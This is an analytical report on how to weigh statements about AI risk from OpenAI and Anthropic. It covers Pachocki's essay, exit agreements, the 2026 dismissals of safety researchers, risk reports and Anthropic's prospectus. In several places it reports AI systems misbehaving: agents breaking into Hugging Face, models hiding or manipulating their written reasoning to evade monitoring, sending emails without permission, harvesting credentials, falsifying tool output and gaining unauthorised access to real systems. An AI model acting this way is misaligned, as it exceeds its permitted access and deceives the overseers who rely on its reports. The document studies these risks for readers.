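Jakub Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist when Sutskever left. In *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer. He expected AI to take over more and more of its own development in the next few years (recursive self-improvement) and feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

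OpenAI's stated view of how hard the problem is has changed little since 2023. The company had no solution for superintelligence then, and Pachocki did not describe one. He also gave much the same explanation, that models learn good behaviour in training but nobody can be sure how they will apply it in unfamiliar situations. His example was from that summer, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned.

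Confidence about timing has changed much more. In 2023 OpenAI hoped to solve the core of the problem by mid-2027. In 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, set no date for a solution. He reported real progress and considered GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warned that alignment might not advance fast enough compared with the models' intelligence. OpenAI had been optimistic in 2023 both that the problem could be solved and that the company was on track to solve it, whereas Pachocki doubted that anyone was on track while development continued at full speed.

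One of his reasons had appeared in a footnote to the 2023 announcement, where Leike and Sutskever noted that their assumptions might fail if models learned to detect and undermine supervision during training. OpenAI later came to rely on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Developers avoid rewarding or punishing this text, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less dependable because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, could do more without writing it out, and increasingly mixed it with messages that developers do have to supervise.

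The proposed remedy has also changed. The announcement mentioned new governance institutions in half a sentence and then described a research programme. Pachocki wanted research but also called for voluntary slowdowns, mandatory safety standards with outside auditors, and international coordination. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he did not specify what would trigger this. Given what happened with the 20% pledge, readers have reason to want a number and a date before treating this as a commitment.

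Parts of the essay flatter OpenAI. Predicting that its models will soon improve themselves is good advertising, and writing "no lab" spreads the blame to competitors. The passage on monitoring is the best evidence in the essay that Pachocki is worried, because admitting that OpenAI's main method for checking its models is weakening brings the company no such benefit. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stressed in a companion post that people still set its research priorities and that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

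In an account published three years later, Pachocki also recalled a night in mid-2023 that he and a colleague spent at the office after early results on reasoning models. They were trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people. At about the same time, OpenAI's announcement said that superintelligence "seems far off now" but could arrive within the decade, which is sooner than "in our lifetime" requires.

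Pachocki signed the essay alone and wrote "I believe" in its most alarming sentences, so it does not show how many of his colleagues agree. In it, his judgment conflicts with his company's strategy. He doubted that greatly accelerating AI research was the right choice for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term, but he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

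## Speaking after leaving: OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and dismissals of 2026

Ilya Sutskever's warm farewell to OpenAI was nearly worthless as evidence of his real beliefs, because he could have lost his shares for criticising the company. Several hundred other people may have left on similar terms, which few outsiders knew about until May 2024.

### How the exit papers worked

A redacted set of papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to a resigning employee consists of a letter and a contract called a General Release. The letter told the employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep any vested units, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The contract set these conditions:

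- The employee could not make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban also protected its directors, officers and investors. It had no end date and no stated exception for remarks that were true.
- The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and close family.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back whatever the employee had received under the contract, including the shares, and recover its legal costs.

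Employers often pay departing staff extra for a promise like this, but OpenAI offered only the shares the employee had already earned. The contract did allow people to obey court orders and give information to government agencies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the amount at stake at roughly $2 million. He said on an internet forum that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. He was still not free to reveal secrets, because he had promised confidentiality when he joined.

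Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17. She wrote that even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. She later reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one of them hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but might never have been able to sell them.

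### The reversal

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should never have existed and that he had not known about it. On May 23 the company told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

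OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. No public counterexample is known, and Kokotajlo kept his. But a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works, so the statement doesn't show how many people kept quiet because they believed they could lose their shares.

Whether Altman knew about the provision is harder to settle. Vox published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that allowed the company holding employees' shares to cancel the shares of anyone who left without signing a release. His signature proves that he had the chance to know, but he may have signed the documents without reading them. Jason Kwon, who had signed the exit letter, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

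Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to staff about his role in the exit agreements. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Anthropic had used similar terms. In July 2024 one of its co-founders confirmed that some severance agreements had included a ban on criticism, though the company had never tied the ban to vested shares. He said Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who raised safety concerns.

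### What the silence had been worth

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists more than 500 former employees who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement. By its compilers' count, only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Several people on the list had gone on to work on AI safety for governments. The compilers asked anyone free of such an agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence easier to interpret.

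Suppose ten people leave a company, and either all or none of them have serious safety concerns. Suppose also that, if free to speak, each would publicly criticise the company with probability 0.3 if worried and 0.02 if not. The chance that all ten stay silent is then about 0.03 (0.7¹⁰) if they are worried and 0.82 (0.98¹⁰) if they are not. A reader who starts at even odds and hears no criticism should put the chance that they are worried at about 3%.

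An exit agreement that made each of the ten people a tenth as likely to speak would raise the chance that all ten stay silent to 0.74 if they are worried and 0.98 if they are not. The reader should then still put the chance that they are worried at 43%. The secrecy clause caused most of the error here, because readers who knew about the ban on criticism could have allowed for it. Without knowing about it, they would have reasoned as if everyone were free to talk and put the chance of worry at 3%.

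These figures rest on the assumption that the agreement had a large effect, which one person who signed it doubted. This former employee, who later worked at METR, replied to the LessWrong post that fear of losing money had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They said they had still felt unable to criticise AI companies openly because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as a neutral expert, and the informal power of the labs, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends inside. OpenAI's reversal removed none of these pressures, so silence remained weak evidence of contentment after May 2024.

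OpenAI released some people only partly from their agreements. Another former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticizing the company but not the duty to keep that ban secret, so they asked for permission before mentioning it.

### What people said once they could speak

William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. That July he said on a podcast that he had resigned because he did not want to end up working for the Titanic of AI. The exit terms are an obvious explanation for the change, though he may also have needed time to decide what he thought. Either way, anyone who took "no comment" to mean he had no complaint was wrong.

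Kokotajlo gave a fuller account in August in an interview with Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that about 16 remained of the about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the technology's risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He also said that he could not speak to why each person had resigned and had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

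The people he counted as having left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic that month to work on alignment. Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. OpenAI had by then dropped the ban on criticism for most people, so his statement is better evidence than Sutskever's farewell. He may have wanted to stay on good terms with his old colleagues, but readers can't count his departure as a vote of no confidence when he denied that it was one.

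### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The signers believed that AI could do serious harm, up to human extinction, and that the companies had information about the danger that they had little obligation to share. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally,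 they asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information about risks public after the other channels had failed.

The letter gave few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the newspaper interview that accompanied the letter. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. According to the letter, confidentiality agreements kept the signers from saying more. That may be true, but someone with nothing specific to report could give the same explanation.

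The one specific complaint held up fairly well. Microsoft denied it, then acknowledged later that month that it had run small tests in India with an early version of the model, which the joint safety board had not reviewed beforehand. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI separately, described the same episode under oath in 2026. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. It sent Goldman almost the same sentence two months later in answer to quite different allegations, so the sentence is not evidence about either set of allegations.

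### What SB 53 protects

California put part of what the signers asked for into law. The whistleblower terms of SB 53, in force since January 2026, bar developers of the most powerful models from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a danger, and from punishing those who do. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give people who use it monthly updates.

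These terms will help regulators more than readers of company publications. They protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so they would not have covered the economists who complained about OpenAI's publication rules. They cover reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A researcher who thinks the company is not on track to align superintelligence would also struggle to present that opinion as a specific and substantial danger. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of the reports, which should at least show outsiders whether employees use the law.

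### The dismissals of October 2026

News broke on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Korbak was also METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which Balesni took part too. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

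OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), reports the next day suggested that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On October 8 the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next morning that it had acted after a "thorough investigation", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

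| Question | The researchers' answer | OpenAI's public answer | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation | They violated "clear policies" | The policies in force that summer, with dates |
| Was contact with METR the reason? | OpenAI told Korbak in person that it was the way he had communicated with METR | It has not linked the firings to METR | The findings of the internal investigation |
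| What did Balesni share? | Material on cross-company safety commitments, with sensitive details removed and his managers informed | Nothing specific | The material and his messages to managers |
| Why did Wang open an executive's email? | She had been given access for recruiting, opened it by accident and reported it within minutes | Nothing specific | Her requests to the IT department |

OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose them. It also has not made public which policies it meant, who received the information or whether anyone was harmed as a result. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, so OpenAI's silence on these points is not much evidence that its case is weak, though a company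 with a weak case would also have reason to say little.

Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can break a rule about information while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they never believed they had gone beyond their jobs, which could be true even if they did break a rule. They also denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press, and pointed out that the story had undermined their own attempt to get several companies to agree on limits.

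The researchers and the company disagreed about whom the researchers could talk to and how, but hardly about the danger itself. Korbak and colleagues warned that people are losing the ability to monitor the most advanced models, and they quoted Jakub Pachocki in support. His published warning therefore matched what at least some of the specialists who worked on the problem believed.

They also praised the company that had just fired them, writing that until the previous week they could disagree openly and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on independent experts. People with a grievance have little reason to invent praise, but this praise also helped their case by making the firings look like a break with the past. Their account seems at odds with Kokotajlo's description of a chilling effect in 2024. OpenAI may have become more open after he left, or a governance researcher trying to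 publish may have met more resistance than alignment researchers talking to METR two years later.

The claim that colleagues were now afraid is harder to assess. The three had already left, so they could only have heard about the fear from others, and a frightened employee is unlikely to confirm it in public. Wang thought the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If many employees believe her, their silence is weaker evidence than it was in September, much as the exit agreements made former employees' silence weaker evidence before 2024.

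### How to weigh people who have left

Former employees have seen internal drafts, budgets and arguments, and they no longer need a manager's approval to describe them. But those who speak publicly are not a random sample of former employees, who are themselves not a random sample of the staff.

A hypothetical company has 100 safety researchers, 30 of them alarmed. Half of the alarmed researchers resign, and so do a tenth of the others. That makes 15 alarmed leavers and 7 calm ones, so 68% of those who left are alarmed, compared with 30% of the original staff. If 40% of the alarmed leavers and 5% of the calm ones talk to journalists, the public will hear from six alarmed leavers and probably no calm ones. Only 15 of the 78 remaining researchers, or 19%, are alarmed, so a survey taken after the resignations would also mislead, by suggesting that alarm had fallen when nobody had changed their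 mind.

Motives can also distort individual accounts. Markov worked for a rival when he accused Altman of lying, and fired employees have reputations to repair. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired for allegedly leaking information, said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive details. Balesni gave a very similar defence two years later. The similarity might mean that OpenAI habitually uses its information rules against safety staff, but anyone facing such an accusation would naturally defend themselves this way. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warned readers that they had only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

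Documents from the time are the best check, because memory and later quarrels can't alter them. Before the exit papers leaked, readers had to choose between believing former staff and believing the company. The papers proved that the threat to people's shares was real, though they could not prove what Altman knew. In the 2026 dispute, Wang's account would probably be the easiest to verify, since IT departments normally record requests to remove access.

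Agreement between former employees is stronger evidence if they left at different times and from different teams. Kokotajlo's complaint about communications staff resembles those of Miles Brundage and Tom Cunningham, who left later and from other teams. Kokotajlo and Brundage worked on related subjects and may have discussed their complaints with each other, but Cunningham was an economist and wrote his farewell message for colleagues. Together, the three accounts are good evidence that OpenAI's publication process frustrated researchers in more than one field. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote one letter together, so it is closer to one account than to three.

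Confirmation from current staff is stronger evidence still, because they have something to lose. Evan Hubinger's endorsement of Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic added more to Coxon's credibility than another resignation would have. A lack of such support is much weaker evidence against an account, especially at a company that has just fired three people.

A personal loss is evidence of sincerity only if the person chose to accept it. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign, and even though he later kept it, his choice is strong evidence that he distrusted OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence for any particular claim he made afterwards, since he had not yet decided what to say. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not choose to lose their jobs, so their dismissals do not show that they believed what they wrote.

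## Anthropic in 2026: a risk report, a prospectus and what staff said

In September 2026, two senior researchers at Anthropic gave blunt opinions under their own names while still working there. The company had published a formal estimate of the danger from its models seven months earlier, and it released a prospectus for potential investors seven weeks later. Outsiders can therefore compare what the company and its staff told three audiences within a year.

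### The February Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered all the company's models, including those used only internally, and rated four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Danger | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| AI that greatly speeds up research and development | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
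| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Sabotage is the category closest to alignment. Anthropic defined it as a model misusing its access inside an organisation in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe, for example by altering the results of safety research. Its example of a serious case was a 50% relative increase in the chance of a global catastrophe, which would raise a 4% chance to 6%. The rating therefore concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, would make a future disaster more likely, not how likely the company thinks a disaster is.

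Anthropic first argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursued dangerous goals. Its earlier models had shown no sign of such goals, and its training tasks seemed too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. The company admitted that the claim about narrowness came from its researchers' intuition. To quantify it, they had an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. Apart from a few environments where the scoring failed, none scored above 18.

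Anthropic then reported that its tests had found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. It added that the model could not do anything ambitious while people were monitoring it, because it had too little ability to reason out of sight or carry out long plans.

The company also published findings that did not help its case. Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent emails without permission, collected login credentials aggressively and falsified the output of tools that failed. When researchers told it to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, it did so significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic called this concerning, and it weakens the claim that the model could not hide anything. In March, the evaluator METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate Anthropic report on the same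 model and found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would have helped.

In the February report, Anthropic wrote that if AI routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do, harmful sabotage would be "highly plausible". Its likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on how well people monitored them. The report rated the present risk very low, and anyone who read only the summary would have missed this serious warning about the foreseeable future.

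### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic revised its assessment twice in the next six months. In April, it described the overall risk from its Claude Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they were very dangerous in a model of that ability, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". The company said it would probably have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risks low. In September, five months after this appeared on the company's website, its head of alignment science made the same point more strongly.

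In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE connected the change to incidents in which the company's models had attacked real computer systems during tests. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty. If the drafters could defend either label, a reader cannot tell from the change how much the drafters' own estimates changed.

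The labels are also compatible with a fairly large risk. In the August report, Anthropic rated it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, hidden misalignment affecting most of their behaviour. If they did, its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. These figures are invented, and a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether 0.8% is low or alarming.

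Outside reviewers at METR have checked some of this. They had access to a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. METR's review of the misalignment section was lighter, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The rating on automated research therefore has stronger outside support than the one on misalignment.

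### The exchange of September 8 and 9

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. On September 8, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

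His accusation was more limited than many people assumed. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build this technology. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared it would. He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

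One of Coxon's two claims about what people believe was that the builders of AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both confirmed that developers fear extinction. Hubinger estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who made clear that he was not speaking for Anthropic, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

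Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. Neither colleague addressed this claim directly. Axios offered some support, reporting that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned" in months of conversations with its journalists. But this doesn't show that the same people sounded calmer in public.

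Marks said that more senior employees are generally more worried, but he gave no figures. If he is right, it may be because senior staff know more about unreleased models and the company's plans. Or Anthropic's first employees, who have had the most time to become senior, may have joined because they were already worried. In that case, the pattern wouldn't be evidence of what senior staff have seen at the company.

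Press coverage overstated Hubinger's claim. The Next Web reported him as saying that his employer had no plan and "is not on a path to finding one", but his own words were "not clearly on track".

### Four months and no shares

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. He could have waited until November, kept the first of them and published the same message. His choice to give them up is good evidence that he considered the matter urgent. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by talking up Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could gain value if people see AI as enormously powerful, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an odd way to raise their price.

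The four months matter more for judging his claim about executives, because a new employee who trains models has had few chances to hear what Anthropic's leaders say in private. He had more chances to hear such things from leaders in his earlier years at OpenAI, but if his claim rests on those years, it may describe OpenAI better than Anthropic.

A critical commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had offered no "receipts", meaning evidence that others could inspect. This is a fair objection to his account of the danger. It is less damaging to his account of what researchers believe, because Hubinger and Marks could confirm their own beliefs without producing a document. It applies fully to the claim about executives, which private emails or meeting notes could support.

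The computer scientist Cal Newport objects to the labs' warnings because he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks their abilities are too uneven and limited. He suspects that an ideology of salvation through technology shapes the thinking of Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and many of their employees. If he is right, the researchers sincerely believe their warnings but are mistaken. His explanation conflicts with the theory that extinction warnings are marketing, although people often use both against the same statements.

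### What they had already said in public

Hubinger had made his fear public long before Coxon resigned. In November 2025 he published a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about the future. He expected the difficult problems to arise when AI systems become smarter than the people overseeing them, and when developers train models on long real-world tasks, because that training could reward the models for seeking power.

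About a month before he warned about future models, Hubinger and a colleague signed an internal review that accepted the pilot sabotage report's "very low" rating for deployed models, although it raised doubts about some of the evidence and arguments, according to Bowman and colleagues. The February report is consistent with both positions, because part of Anthropic's case was that it did not use the extremely long or real-world training tasks that could plausibly encourage power-seeking, which are much the same tasks that Hubinger worried about.

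He had explained his reasons ten months before the September post, so he was not reacting only to the summer's security incidents or repeating Coxon in the excitement of the moment.

Anthropic itself had been saying similar things since at least March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, it wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which controlling AI more capable than people is impossible. The journalist Kevin Roose visited the company that summer and wrote, in a passage that Willison quoted, that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations there.

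*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When he gave that range in a 2023 podcast interview, he was talking about a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation and included deliberate misuse by people, so his estimate covers more than Hubinger's. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) cites his September warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet.

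These remarks are hard to read as an attempt to sound sensible. Amodei may be even more frightened in private, and other executives may be more guarded than he is. But anyone who had followed Anthropic's leaders closely would have known that they considered extinction possible. Hubinger added the blunt admission that there was no plan yet for the hardest part of the problem.

### Why a prospectus lists every danger

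Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26. The section on risk factors, the things that could make investors lose money, takes up about 93 of 335 pages by Ortutay's count. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

That section contains the sentence that made headlines, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed in full. Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concerns are that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could", without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that this applies particularly if people misuse or weaponise the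 systems or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy, or if the systems replicate.

Most newspapers quoted only the words about existential risks. In the full sentence, Anthropic reports that unnamed people have these concerns about systems more advanced than some unspecified level, if safeguards are missing. It does not say that it shares the concerns.

Securities law gives a company good reason to include such a sentence whatever its researchers think. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a prospectus to discuss the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how probable it is and how large its effect would be.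 A 0.1% chance of losing a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion. Lawyers might therefore want to mention a catastrophe even if every researcher they consulted thought it very improbable.

The penalties also encourage companies to list more risks, since shareholders sue mainly over dangers that a company left out. They have little reason to sue over a warning that proved unnecessary, because if it had any effect, it let them buy the shares for less. Warnings can also protect optimistic forecasts in a prospectus, since US courts may excuse a forecast that turned out wrong if specific cautions accompanied it.

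Suppose lawyers for an AI company would include a sentence on existential risk with probability 0.95 if its researchers were worried and 0.8 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a reader who sees the sentence should raise the probability that the researchers are worried from 0.5 to only 0.54.

The figure of 0.8 may be too high. The risk factors of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, filled only about 38 pages, and Mills thought Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. So AI companies' lawyers don't write this sentence automatically. But a less alarming filing doesn't prove that a company's leaders are calm. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has repeatedly put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%.

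The State of AI, a news site, argued that the filing deserves more trust than Anthropic's earlier warnings. For years, talk of existential risk had helped the company stand out as the careful lab, whereas managers are legally liable for what a prospectus says they believe could go wrong. But they are liable mainly for saying too little. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be a false statement if the speaker doesn't hold it. The filing's sentence on existential risk, however, reports other people's concerns rather than Anthropic's opinion, so it would be true even if no director shared them.

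Liability makes a prospectus much better evidence about past events. Federal courts have held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as only a possibility after it has happened. When Anthropic tells investors that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, or that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, readers can be fairly sure this is true. Anthropic also wrote that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result", as Nolan reported. This warning is closer to its alignment researchers' worries than the famous sentence is.

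The warning did not obviously cost Anthropic much money. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each before its stock market debut on November 19, and they ended the first day 17% higher, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warning. But investors had read about the danger for years, so repeating it in the prospectus was hardly a statement against interest.

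### Extreme or played down

Journalists generally found the filing astonishing. Mills called it "unusually candid" and described its contents as the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), called the warning extraordinary for a company that hoped to profit from the same technology.

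In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took almost the opposite view. He wrote that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", along with how much it would pay for safety.

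Mills and Reuters compared Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, few of which discuss the end of humanity. Mowshowitz judged it against what he already knew its leaders had said elsewhere. A comparison with the September posts mostly supports his reading.

| Subject | Hubinger and Marks in September | Wording in the prospectus or its draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whether insiders fear extinction | "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | "Concerns have been raised" |
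| How likely it is | More than 10% within a decade | No figure in the sentence on existential risk |
| Whether safety is keeping up | No plan yet for superintelligence | Models may advance faster than safety measures |
| Why the company keeps going | Commercial pressure and less responsible rivals | Frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" |

The company's wording is softer in every row. The most important difference is between "do not yet have a plan" and "may advance faster", because Hubinger described the present and the prospectus describes a possibility. Lawyers might answer that lacking a plan for systems that don't exist is not an event the company needs to disclose to investors in the present tense.

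The length of the risk section is weak evidence of the danger from AI, because much of the section covers computing contracts, data centres, a dispute with the Pentagon and other threats to the business. Mills's comparison included Quantinuum, a quantum computer company that used 50,400 words to describe its risks.

The September posts may have contributed to the sentence's inclusion. On September 10 Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini would handle the subject. Once Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, had publicly given odds above 10%, any shareholder suing after a disaster could quote those odds, so leaving the danger out would have been reckless. If that is why the lawyers included the sentence, it repeats what staff had already said and adds no independent evidence.

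The dates do not settle this. Reuters found the phrase in a draft it reviewed in late September, after the posts, but Anthropic had first filed confidentially in June. The SEC requires companies to make such drafts public before they market the shares, so anyone can check whether the June version contained the phrase. If it did, the lawyers had identified the danger independently of Coxon.

### Whether the statements conflict

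Like the September system card, the Risk Report covers only existing models, so it can differ from Hubinger's ten-year estimate without contradicting it. The prospectus instead covers anything that could reduce the value of the shares while someone owns them.

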